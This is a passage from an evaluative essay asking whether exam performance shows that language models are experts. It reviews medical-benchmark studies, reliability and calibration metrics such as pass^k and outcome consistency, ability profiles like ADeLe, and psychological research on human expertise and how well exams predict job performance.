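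The most popular of these is MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the American medical licensing exam. For each question whose answer was a drug or a diagnosis, Alaa and colleagues found ten cases at a large teaching hospital in which the doctor's plan included the same drug or diagnosis. They tested GPT-4, Llama 3 and five specialised medical models on the questions and the cases. GPT-4 got 71% of the exam questions right but only 28% of the hospital cases. Llama 3 got only 54% of the exam questions right, but its 48% on the cases was the highest of any model. Across the seven models, exam scores and case scores were almost uncorrelated.

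Alaa and colleagues also calculated how often a model handled a hospital case correctly when it had answered the matching exam question correctly. If the exam were a perfect guide, this rate would be close to 100%. For GPT-4 it was 29%, compared with 28% on all cases. For the other models, the rate was between 3 and 14 percentage points higher than on all cases.

The experiment has some serious weaknesses that make these figures less damning than they look. GPT-4 often gave no answer to the hospital notes, so refusals may account for part of its low score. Two patients who receive the same drug may have little else in common, so a "matching" case may not test the same knowledge. Premise 3 compares models with people, but no doctors worked through the same notes under the same scoring. Doctors with high exam marks might also disagree with their colleagues' recorded decisions quite often. The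 seven models tested are also well behind current ones.

Other researchers alter the exam questions. If a model answers correctly because it knows medicine, changes that don't affect the medical content should have little effect on its score. Alaa and colleagues found that all their models did worse on MedQA as the number of answer options grew. This is weak evidence by itself, because anybody who sometimes guesses does worse with more options. Changing the order of the options is a better test, since the order shouldn't matter to a candidate who knows the answer. Sühr and colleagues cite work by Gupta and colleagues (2024), who found that reordering the options can lower models' accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark.

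In *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), Suhana Bedi and colleagues made a harsher change, replacing the correct option in 68 medical questions with "None of the other answers", which became the right choice. A candidate who had only learned to associate certain symptoms with a familiar answer would no longer find that answer on the list. The loss in accuracy ranged from under 10 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, to nearly 40 for Llama 3.3. Some loss is normal, because students find such questions harder too. The difference between the models suggests that this weakness depends on how developers train them, and the weakness may have shrunk since.

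Models and people can also respond differently to rewording. *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as a Reflection of Human Cognition* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) reports that after slight changes to thirty moral scenarios, models' ratings agreed less with people's, by an amount that varied between models. Moral ratings have no answer key, so this result bears less directly on exams.

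In García-Hidalgo's study, a program that used only surface features of the questions, such as the length of the options, got 34% right, about the same as always picking the longest option. The models' high scores must therefore have depended on much more than such features. The models did worse on questions with images, and worse still when García-Hidalgo withheld the images, so they evidently got some information from the pictures.

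Andrew Bean and colleagues ran the study least like an exam, a randomised trial reported in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 members of the public written scenarios, from a set of ten, in which somebody falls ill. The participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what to do, such as calling an ambulance or staying at home. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used any source they liked.

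When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, no better than people without a model. Participants often left out important symptoms, and some ignored correct suggestions from the model.

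Patients also leave things out when they talk to doctors, and a good doctor asks for the missing details, so the users are not simply to blame for the result. Medical students learn to ask on the wards, whereas a written question supplies every relevant fact. The trial is therefore good evidence that a model's skill with written cases did not carry over to conversations with patients, at least for models from 2024. It would be better evidence about premise 3 if some participants had talked to a doctor through the same chat window.

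### Memorised questions

Medical exams are especially vulnerable to memorisation because past questions and their answers circulate online and in revision books. In the equation, a memorised answer raises τ for that question, since the model answers correctly whatever its level of the trait. Zeinfeld and colleagues admit that leaked questions may explain some of the success of the newest chatbots, and that a question could look easy for chatbots only because they have seen it before.

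Success on unpublished questions weakens this explanation. Candidates sat the Spanish exams in January 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had released the models that García-Hidalgo tested. Those models can't have learned the questions in training, and the best still got 94.8%. Some questions may resemble those of earlier years, but human candidates practise on past papers too.

A model can have an unfair advantage even on a new exam paper. Developers can train it heavily on the type of question the exam uses without showing it any of the actual questions, much as a tutor drills pupils in exam technique. Its marks may then rise faster than its knowledge. As a remedy, Sühr and colleagues mention giving every model the same extra practice before comparing them.

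Ruling out memorisation doesn't establish invariance either. The Spanish questions were new to the models, yet different questions were hard for the models than for the human candidates. Mathematicians wanted a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture for its own sake, so they didn't need to ask what else its author could do. A correct exam answer, by contrast, is valuable for what it predicts about the candidate's later work. For models, the few measurements of how well it predicts that work come mostly from outdated systems.

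## The view that each expert trait needs its own test

A hospital that cannot tell what a model's exam mark predicts can instead test the model for the traits the hospital cares about. People who hold the third view would draw up a profile of separately measured traits, with a result for each, rather than ask whether the model is an expert. A model that sorts referral letters has to treat the same letter the same way every time, but it doesn't need to come up with original questions. A model that suggests research projects may need that originality but not the consistency.

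### The argument from safety engineering

Airlines operate roughly 100,000 flights a day, so if 99.9% of them landed safely, there would be about a hundred crashes daily. That success rate would be excellent in an exam but is far too low as a safety standard, so regulators set other requirements. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) surveys these requirements in aviation, nuclear power, car making and similar industries. The American aviation regulator, for example, requires flight-critical software to run exactly the same way each time and sets a target rate of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

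Rabanser and colleagues found four properties that recur across these industries. A dependable system gives the same result under the same conditions (consistency), keeps working when conditions change (robustness), fails in ways that people can foresee (predictability), and does limited harm when it fails (safety). They want developers to measure all four in AI agents, alongside accuracy. In one of their examples, two agents that manage files are each 80% accurate. One occasionally puts a file in the wrong folder, while the other has permanently deleted documents from a shared drive. Their scores match because accuracy counts every failure equally.

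The comparison with aircraft has limits. Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet state the conditions for a language model agent, which may encounter any web page or instruction, and that it is often unclear what counts as a failure. No one could therefore certify such an agent to one error per billion hours. Rabanser and colleagues also accept that consistency can be a drawback, since a brainstorming tool that gave the same ideas every time would be of little use.

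### Profiles of ability

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues proposed one such profile in *A Definition of AGI* (2025). They define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and take their ten abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of human test results. Each ability is worth ten points. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories. A builder with this profile might calculate every load correctly but not remember in month nine why the drain was moved in month two. Both models are now old, but their results illustrate how a total score can obscure large differences between abilities.

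Hendrycks and colleagues warn about this and recommend reporting the whole profile. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that giving all ten abilities equal weight treats intelligence as a flat checklist. The total also depends on the kind of average used, and GPT-5's drops from 57 to zero under the geometric mean (the tenth root of the product of its ten scores). *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) compares models under a range of averages, arguing that a person with an extreme weakness in one ability usually has serious trouble functioning. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reads the definition as requiring parity on every ability, so that no system with such gaps qualifies. A hospital can ignore most of this dispute because it only has to look up the abilities a particular job needs.

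*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to match abilities to jobs. Its method, ADeLe, rates each question from 0 to 5 or more on 18 scales, such as how much logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science it demands. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and on a sample its ratings agreed closely with those of five people. After a model answers the questions, Zhou and colleagues plot how often it succeeds at each level of each scale, leaving out questions that rate higher on another scale. They define the model's ability on a scale as the level at which it succeeds half the time.

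A model's average score depends on how many hard questions the test includes. The largest version of Llama 3.1, for example, had an ability of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If Zhou and colleagues had added thousands of copies of the hardest questions, its average would have fallen below 40%, but its ability would still have been 4.3.

The ratings also help to predict individual answers. Zhou and colleagues trained a program to estimate, from a question's ratings, how likely a given model was to answer it correctly. Given one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, the program gave the first a higher chance about 81% of the time on types of task it had not seen, and 75% of the time on entirely new benchmarks. A prediction based only on the model's average mark would give both questions the same chance.

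Both proposals still depend mostly on right answers. ADeLe has a scale for recognising the limits of one's knowledge, but a model scores well on it by correctly answering questions that require this skill, without having to report its confidence. Reynolds points out that Hendrycks and colleagues test each system only once. Researchers can't measure consistency without repeating the questions, or calibration without knowing how confident the system was.

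### Measuring consistency

Suppose two systems take the same 100-question exam many times, and both average 90%. System A always solves the same 90 questions and fails the other ten. System B has a 90% chance of solving each question on every attempt.

Two measures with confusingly similar names separate these systems. The first, pass@k, is the share of tasks that a system solves in at least one of k attempts, while pass^k ("pass hat k") is the share that it solves in all k. If p is the chance of solving a particular task in one attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

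pass@k = average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over all tasks

pass^k = average of p^k over all tasks

System A always answers ninety of the questions correctly and always misses the other ten, so both measures are 0.90 however often it tries. System B has a 0.9 chance of answering each question correctly on any attempt. Its pass^4, the chance of getting a question right in all four attempts, is 0.9^4, or 0.656. Its pass@4, the chance of getting it right at least once in four attempts, is 1 − 0.1^4, or 0.9999.

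Researchers can't observe p, so they estimate these measures from repeated attempts. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer service that introduced pass^k, uses groups of attempts. Four attempts at a task form six pairs. If three of the attempts succeed, three of the pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 for that task is 0.5. Every pair contains at least one success, so pass@2 is 1.

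Rabanser and colleagues use a third measure, outcome consistency:

outcome consistency = average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks

The score is based on the variance of a yes-or-no result, p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the system solves the task. This variance is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing the variance by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives (2p − 1)². A task that the system always solves or always fails therefore scores 1, and one that it solves half the time scores 0.

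| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass^4 | 0.90 | 0.656 |
| pass@4 | 0.90 | 0.9999 |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.64 |

A system that fails every question every time also scores 1 on outcome consistency, so the score means little without the system's accuracy. Estimates from only a few attempts tend to be too high, because those attempts can agree by chance. Rabanser and colleagues use five attempts per question, which would give B an average score of about 0.71 instead of 0.64.

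The right measure depends on the job. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough and pass^k where users expect the same behaviour every time. So pass@k suits a mathematician with a proof checker, while pass^k suits a pharmacist. In other settings, pass@k can make a system look much better than it is. A system that succeeds one time in six has a pass@10 of 84%. Brooker (2026), in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, complains that pass@k is among the most common measures for agents.

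Real agents can score very differently on the two measures. *E-Bench* (2026) tests agents on multi-step tasks that require changing a product's data exactly as instructed. Its best performer, Kimi-K3, had a pass@3 of 87.6% and a pass^3 of 58.8%.

B looks worse in most of the table, but its failures are easier to repair in one respect. If B answers each question three times and the majority answer is used, it will be right at least 97% of the time, because at least two of the three answers must be wrong for the majority to be wrong. Asking A again doesn't help. But once users have found the ten questions that A fails, they can give those to a person. They can't do this with B because it may fail on any question.

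### Measuring confidence

The next three measures require the system to state, for each answer, how likely it is to be right. Researchers usually calculate calibration error by sorting the answers into bins, such as all those with a confidence between 80% and 90%. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

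calibration error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total. A perfectly calibrated system has an error of 0.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence c and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (c − y)² over all answers

Lower is better, though Rabanser and colleagues subtract both this score and the calibration error from 1 so that higher is better.

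Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Statisticians call it AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A tie usually counts as half, so a system whose confidence is unrelated to whether it is right scores 0.5, and one that is always more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones scores 1. Rabanser and colleagues give no credit for ties.

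Suppose a system answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly and states 90% confidence in every answer. All the answers fall into one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 90%, so the calibration error is zero. The Brier score is 0.9 × (0.1)² + 0.1 × (0.9)² = 0.09. But a reader can't tell from the confidence figures which ten answers are wrong. The table compares this with two other ways the same system could state its confidence.

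| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Brier score | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 0 | 0.09 | 0.5 |
| 60% on right answers, 50% on wrong ones | 0.41 | 0.169 | 1 |
| 100% on right answers, 0% on wrong ones | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The system in the middle row is badly calibrated, but a hospital might well prefer it to the one in the top row. The hospital could catch all ten mistakes by sending a doctor every answer the system gave with 50% confidence. Yet the top-row system gets the better Brier score. This is a problem with using the Brier score alone to summarise predictability, as Rabanser and colleagues do, and a good reason to report discrimination separately.

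The right level of confidence also depends on whether the system is more like A or B. B has a 0.9 chance of success on every question, so 90% is the best possible estimate before it answers. A always fails the same ten questions, so if it recognised its weak points, it could do much better by stating a confidence near zero on those questions and near 100% on the rest.

### Whether better models will make these tests redundant

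A system that gets everything right is automatically consistent, and it can be perfectly calibrated by stating 100% confidence every time. One could therefore argue that developers only need to keep raising accuracy, and that measuring consistency and calibration separately is a waste of effort. Rabanser and colleagues agree that this holds at perfect accuracy, but reply that agents are still far from it on realistic tasks.

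The formulas show how close to perfect a system must be. For a given average accuracy, a system like A has the highest possible pass^4 and outcome consistency, and a system like B has the lowest.

| Average accuracy | Possible pass^4 | Possible outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.13 to 0.60 | 0.04 to 1 |
| 90% | 0.66 to 0.90 | 0.64 to 1 |
| 99% | 0.96 to 0.99 | 0.96 to 1 |

When a system scores 99% on a test, a separate check of its consistency would find little, but almost nothing about its consistency can be inferred from a score of 60%. The objection is therefore nearly right about exams such as GPQA Diamond, where the best scores are above 96%, but much weaker for work like the tasks in E-Bench, where Kimi-K3 had the best average in July 2026, at 73.8%. Rabanser and colleagues found that two years of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability, and they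 expect researchers to keep designing harder tasks as models improve.

Even a very accurate system needs a separate test of discrimination, which is how well its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. A system that is right 99% of the time and states 99% confidence on every answer gives no indication of which answers are wrong. A pharmacy chain that used it for a million prescriptions would have about 10,000 errors to find. Other expert traits, such as the ability to formulate problems, are even less related to what exams measure.

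### People rarely take such tests

Candidates for a medical licence don't have to answer the same question four times or state their confidence in each answer as a percentage. If we call them experts without these tests, it may seem unfair to require the tests of a model.

Some human experts also face tests of particular traits. Glenn Brier devised his score in 1950 to judge weather forecasts, and airlines regularly put pilots through simulated emergencies. A new doctor's years on the wards provide much of the same evidence, and hospitals can also draw on a long record of other doctors. The ADeLe Team, the group behind Zhou and colleagues' method, points out that the structure of human abilities is very stable over time, whereas developers keep producing AI systems with new abilities. A hospital's experience with last year's doctors is therefore a fair guide to this year's, but last year's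 models may be a poor guide to their successors, so it is reasonable to ask for more direct evidence about a candidate with no comparable record.

The objection is stronger when someone wants to interpret the results. Without figures for specialists, there is no way to tell whether an outcome consistency of 0.64 is worse than theirs, and those figures would be hard to collect because people remember questions they have seen before. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, would compare systems and people on the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. Its profile has ten parts, including metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking, for which the paper says good tests are still lacking. But the human sample would consist of adults with at least a secondary education, because the proposal is about general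 intelligence. A profile of expertise would need cardiologists or tax lawyers to take the same tests. Until they do, a hospital could use a profile to decide whether a model is dependable enough for a job, but not whether it is as dependable as the people who do that job now.

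## Do the expert traits go together in people

Psychologists have been testing human experts since the 1940s, though usually on only one or two traits at a time. Their results bear on premise 1, the claim that among people, high scores on expert exams go with the other expert traits. Whether this holds depends heavily on the profession, and sometimes on which part of the job a person is doing.

### What experts have besides facts

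In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud as they chose a move. Masters quickly thought of a few very good moves, while novices considered more moves with less direction (Larrick and Feiler, 2015, *Expertise in Decision Making*), so the masters evidently didn't win by calculating more.

In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon tried to find out what sets chess masters apart from weaker players. They showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner a chess position for five seconds, then asked each to rebuild it from memory. On middle-game positions from real games, with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 pieces correctly at the first attempt, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When Chase and Simon arranged the pieces at random, the master lost his advantage, and all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions.

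So the master's memory was no better in general. Chase and Simon argued that he recognised familiar groups of four or five pieces and remembered each group as a unit. The timing fits this, because the players put down several pieces in quick succession, paused for more than two seconds, then put down several more. The study had only three players, and in later experiments strong players usually remembered random boards slightly better than weaker players did, but their advantage was much larger on real boards.

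Physicists also recognise patterns that beginners miss. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, 1981), eight advanced PhD students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course sorted 24 textbook problems by how they would solve them, without pencil or paper to work out the answers first. The undergraduates grouped problems that looked alike, such as those with blocks on inclined planes. The PhD students grouped problems that depend on the same law, such as the conservation of energy, even when one involved a spring and the other a slope. The PhD students also took longer, spending 45 seconds per problem compared with the undergraduates' 30.

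Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 new problems in which the objects and the laws varied separately. Two of the problems differed only in the final question, but they required different laws. A novice sorted the set entirely by appearance. A physics professor sorted all but one of the problems by the intended law. These were single cases, but they support the interpretation of the first experiment.

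An exam mark may not distinguish a student who has memorised a method for inclined planes from one who sees that energy is conserved, because both can get the right answer to a standard question. Only the second student is likely to notice when a problem about an inclined plane needs a different method.

The psychologist Anders Ericsson studied how people acquire such abilities. In Larrick and Feiler's account of his work, top performance often takes about ten years or 10,000 hours, although some chess players have become grandmasters in 3,000. Researchers got the larger figure by counting the hours of people who had already succeeded, so we can't tell from it how many others practised as long and remained mediocre. Hours alone are also not enough, since a tennis player who only plays beginners soon stops improving. People improve through what Ericsson called deliberate practice, which means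 concentrating on a specific task beyond their current ability.

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, a philosopher and an engineer, described the same process from the learner's side, as five stages: novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert. A novice driver changes gear at the speed her instructor gave her, while an expert changes gear without thinking and may be unable to explain how she knew when. Michael Polanyi and Harry Collins discuss this kind of knowledge as tacit knowledge. The stages are descriptions rather than measurements, but if they are roughly right, questions about rules mostly test what people learn in the early stages.

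All of this research favours premise 1, because it describes expertise as a set of traits that people acquire together through years of practice. But it concentrates on fields such as chess and physics, where experts are plainly better than everyone else. Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, points out that researchers who study decisions had mostly looked at other fields, such as clinical psychology, and their findings about experts were much less flattering.

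### Experts who know much and predict badly

In the subtitle of a 1991 review, Colin Camerer and Eric Johnson asked how experts can "know so much and predict so badly". They were interested in predictions such as which applicants will do well at university and which offenders will commit another crime. According to a summary by Hambrick (1998), they found that a simple statistical formula often predicts better than an experienced professional, and that training helped but experience often didn't. In some kinds of clinical assessment, for example, professionals did better than novices but no better than graduate students.

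Camerer and Johnson largely blame rules that combine several facts into a story. Hambrick gives the example of a woman who hallucinated a raven beside her husband's head and said it reminded her of Edgar Allan Poe's poem. A clinical psychologist concluded that she imagined herself dying or leaving her husband, like Lenore in the poem. The psychologist needed a lot of knowledge to think of this, but that doesn't make it a reliable way to assess patients. Six facts about a patient can form 15 different pairs, so an imaginative expert can nearly always find some combination that seems to explain the case.

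Psychologists have since compared professionals with formulas many times. Kahneman and Klein's *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* cites a review of 136 such studies, mostly from medicine and clinical psychology. The formulas were more accurate in 63 studies and the professionals in eight, with no difference in the other 65.

Part of the reason is that experts are inconsistent. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg reported an experiment in which 29 clinicians judged from personality test profiles whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, he calculated a formula that imitated that person's judgements by weighting the test's 11 scales. On new patients, the formula was almost always more accurate than the clinician it imitated. It used only the clinician's own way of weighing the evidence, but applied it the same way every time. The clinicians had useful knowledge but applied it too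 inconsistently to get the full benefit.

Experts can also lack calibration. In a project that ran for almost twenty years, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked experts to forecast political and economic events. *Expert Political Judgment*, a summary of his 2005 book of the same name, explains that the experts divided ten points among three possible outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Giving an outcome seven points amounted to giving it a 70% chance, so Tetlock could compare the experts' confidence with the results. Kahneman and Klein report that the experts' long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers, while Larrick and Feiler call the experts marginally better than novices.

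Even scientists who study behaviour can be poor at predicting it. In *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists*, Bowen (2022) analysed 640 professionals' predictions of the results of experiments in their own field. The professionals did no better, and often worse, than simple rules such as assuming that an attempt to change people's behaviour has no effect. Yet many of them could presumably have passed a demanding exam on the field's methods and findings.

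### Regular environments and prompt feedback

Some professions are much better calibrated than people in general, who are right only about 70% of the time when they are 90% confident. Larrick and Feiler describe a 1977 study in which rain fell on 90% of the occasions when weather forecasters had given it a 90% chance. Experienced bridge players are also almost perfectly calibrated about their own game. But in several early studies, practising clinical psychologists were no better at diagnosis than psychology students.

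Daniel Kahneman had spent his career documenting errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals who make good decisions under pressure. They expected to disagree when they wrote their article together, but they agreed about when to trust an expert's intuition. The environment has to be regular enough to learn from, and the expert needs to have had a good opportunity to learn it through long practice with quick, clear feedback.

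A weather forecaster works in a regular environment and gets quick feedback. Air pressure and wind are good clues to tomorrow's weather, and by tomorrow she will know whether she was right. Political history may be too irregular for long-term forecasts, however much an expert reads. A clinical psychologist may work in a more regular environment but never learn whether a diagnosis was correct.

Misleading feedback can be worse than none. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his intuitions by feeling the patients' tongues, but he didn't wash his hands between patients, so he gave many of them the disease and grew more confident in his diagnostic skill with each new case.

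These two conditions explain why a person can be an expert at only part of a job. Shanteau listed nurses, physicians and auditors both among the professions whose members perform well and among those whose members perform poorly. An auditor may be good at checking unpaid bills but much worse at spotting fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) found that the accuracy of temperature and rain forecasts varied much more between tasks than between forecasters.

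Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule. It matters for abstention because people are not good at noticing when they have left the area where their intuitions are reliable. A financial analyst who is good at judging whether a company will sell its products may feel just as sure about whether its shares are underpriced, which is a much harder question. Klein's engineers and weather forecasters did tend to refuse questions outside their field, but they worked in professions with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for mistakes.

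Knowledge of the subject therefore doesn't guarantee good calibration, and exams often can't include the forecasts that need it. An examiner can ask a political scientist how coalitions form, but can't mark a prediction about an election ten years away. Wright, Bolger and Rowe likewise conclude in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk* that experts often estimate probabilities poorly in fields that lack relevant data or feedback.

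### Scoring judgement without an answer key

Many expert judgements have no agreed correct answer against which to mark them, such as the right grade for an essay or the right sentence for a burglar. David Weiss and James Shanteau proposed a measure for such cases in *Empirical assessment of expertise*. They argue that an expert must at least respond differently to different cases and similarly to similar ones. Their Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau index, or CWS, divides the first quality by the lack of the second:

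CWS = discrimination / inconsistency

Discrimination here means telling cases apart, not being more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. To calculate the index, researchers show the expert each case at least twice. They usually measure discrimination by how much the expert's average ratings vary from case to case (the mean square between cases), and inconsistency by how much the ratings of the same case vary (the mean square within cases).

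Suppose three doctors rate the risk to three patients from 0 to 100, and each sees every patient's notes twice without realising it.

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 | Patient 3 | CWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor A | 20, 30 | 50, 60 | 80, 90 | 36 |
| Doctor B | 40, 60 | 45, 65 | 50, 70 | 0.25 |
| Doctor C | 80, 90 | 50, 60 | 20, 30 | 36 |

For Doctor A, the mean square between cases is 1,800 and the mean square within cases is 50, so the index, which is the first divided by the second, is 36. Doctor B hardly distinguishes between the patients, and her two ratings of the same patient differ by 20 points, so her index is 0.25. Doctor C gives the same ratings as Doctor A but in reverse order, so C has the same index as A, even though C's ratings are dangerously wrong if A is right. An astrologer with a strict system could also get a very high index.

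A high CWS is therefore necessary for expertise but not sufficient. It is also more useful in some fields than in others. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) cites a study of experienced golfers in which CWS was strongly related to putting accuracy. But when Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins, in *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate the risk in various weather conditions, the groups' CWS scores did not differ significantly. Flight experience was also unrelated to CWS. Without correct answers, it is hard to tell whether the pilots were no better at these judgements or the index failed to detect that they were.

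Doctors are not always consistent. Mellers and colleagues describe a Swedish experiment in which 27 family doctors estimated the probability of heart failure in 45 written cases, five of which appeared twice. The two estimates for the same case were within ten percentage points of each other 62% of the time, but differed by more than twenty points 13% of the time. These doctors had all passed their exams, so a hospital can't assume that a licensed doctor will always treat the same illness the same way.

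### Several traits in the same people

Most of this research measures one trait in one profession. Mellers and colleagues measured several traits in the same people, which tests more directly whether the traits of good judgement go together. Their main group was "superforecasters", the most accurate 2% of the thousands of people who had competed to predict world events in tournaments funded by an American intelligence research agency. The researchers compared the superforecasters with ordinary forecasters from the tournaments and with undergraduates who had no forecasting experience.

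Superforecasters, ordinary forecasters and undergraduates gave numbers for phrases such as "likely" and "almost certain" in one task and solved probability problems in another. In one problem, 1% of the women who take a screening test have breast cancer. The test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. Of 1,000 women, about eight with cancer and 95 without it will test positive, so a woman with a positive result has about an 8% chance of having cancer. Among the superforecasters, 40% got this right, compared with 18% of the ordinary forecasters and 11% of the undergraduates.

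As a group, the superforecasters did best or tied for best on every task. But the correlations between the abilities were low, ranging from 0.08 to 0.39 and averaging 0.20. A correlation of 1 would mean that one ability perfectly predicted another, and a correlation of 0 would mean that one would not help predict the other.

Mellers and colleagues also combined the abilities into a single score. Its correlation with being a superforecaster was 0.46 in one survey and 0.60 in the other, or 0.73 and 0.84 after they corrected for unreliable measurement. They conclude that good judgement may be more unified than psychologists had thought. The corrected figures probably exaggerate this unity, however, because the sample mixed an elite group who had worked together in teams with undergraduates about half their age. Education and experience could raise several abilities at once.

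The superforecasters also suggest that people can be well calibrated without being specialists in the subject. They came from fields such as pharmacy, photography and computer science, and the tournament covered too many topics for anyone to be a specialist in all of them. Mellers and colleagues cite a study in which the superforecasters' forecasts were about 30% more accurate than those of American intelligence analysts on the same questions.

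People who work in a field don't necessarily know which of their colleagues have the best judgement. In *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011), 123 experts in medicine, ecology and related subjects rated how well they and the others in their workshop would answer factual questions. Their ratings of themselves correlated strongly with their colleagues' ratings of them (0.85). But a person's standing among colleagues was not significantly related to the accuracy of their answers in any of the six workshops. The workshops were small and asked at most ten questions each, so a modest relationship could easily have gone undetected. In five of the six, the more highly rated people tended to give somewhat more accurate final answers.

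### How well exams predict work

The best evidence on exams comes from employers and hospitals. In 2022, Paul Sackett and colleagues reanalysed decades of research on hiring methods. They estimated a correlation of 0.40 between job performance and scores on job knowledge tests, which are the closest thing in this research to a professional exam. Their estimates were 0.31 for tests of general cognitive ability and 0.42 for structured interviews, in which every applicant answers the same questions.

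If test scores and job performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.40 means that someone with an above-average score has about a 63% chance of performing above average at work, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Employers find this useful because they hire many people and gain a little each time, but it doesn't reliably predict how any one person will perform.

Doctors' exam marks also help predict their patients' risk of death. John Norcini and colleagues (2014) studied foreign-trained doctors treating heart patients in Pennsylvania. Each additional point on an American licensing exam was associated with a 0.2% lower risk of death, or about 4% for a typical difference of 20 points between doctors. Bradley Gray and colleagues (2024) studied nearly 7,000 newly trained American hospital doctors. Patients whose doctors scored in the top quarter on the certification exam were 8%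 less likely to die within seven days of admission than patients of doctors in the bottom quarter. So if 35 in every 1,000 patients died under the lower-scoring doctors, about 32 would die under the higher-scoring ones.

Gray and colleagues also found that senior doctors' ratings of the same people at the end of their training did not predict patients' deaths. This is a point in favour of exams, and it weakens the assumption that supervisors on the wards reliably pick up whatever an exam misses.

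Researchers usually underestimate how much we can learn from a mark in studies like these, because correlations shrink when they study only the people who passed. This effect is called range restriction. Among professional basketball players, for example, height is a poor guide to who scores the most points, since nearly all of them are tall. It would be a much better guide if the teams included people picked at random.

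If r is the correlation among everyone who takes an exam, and u is the spread of marks among those admitted divided by the spread among everyone, the correlation among those admitted is

r_admitted = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Spread here means the standard deviation, and the formula assumes that admission depends only on the exam. If r is 0.50 and a profession admits the top half of candidates, u is about 0.60 and the correlation falls to 0.33. If it admits only the top tenth, u is about 0.41.

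| Who is in the study | Correlation between exam mark and work |
|---|---|
| Everyone who took the exam | 0.50 |
| The top half | 0.33 |
| The top tenth | 0.23 |

The exam is equally informative about the original candidates in all three rows, but a researcher who saw only the last row might conclude that the exam predicts very little.

A well-known 1998 review put the correlation between cognitive ability and job performance at 0.51, while Sackett and colleagues put it at 0.31. Much of the difference comes from the correction for range restriction. Sackett and colleagues argue that earlier researchers raised their figures too much because they assumed employers had selected more strictly on cognitive tests than they really had.

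A similar dispute followed a study of American physics PhDs by Casey Miller and colleagues (2019). They used records of roughly one in eight physics PhD students from 2000 to 2010 to test whether scores on the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), which many universities then required, predicted who would finish. Scores on the GRE physics test did not significantly predict completion. Among American students with physics degrees, completion rates differed by less than ten percentage points between those who scored near the bottom and those who scored near the top on the GRE's mathematics section. Undergraduate grades predicted completion more reliably.

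The physicist Michael Weissman objected that the study included only students whom universities had admitted. A department that accepts someone with a poor GRE score usually likes something else about them, such as an excellent research project. The low scorers in the data were therefore stronger in other ways than low scorers in general, which would hide some of the test's predictive power. The objection is good, but it doesn't establish how much stronger the relationship would have been among all applicants. A PhD also takes years, so a timed exam could plausibly be a weak guide to who finishes one.

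### Shared ability or shared training

Premise 1 is true, but the connection is modest for most traits. It is strongest where people get quick and clear feedback, and very weak for long-term forecasts. Peer reviewers, who know their subject well, also miss many of the errors that researchers plant in papers. What this implies about a language model depends on why the connection exists in people.

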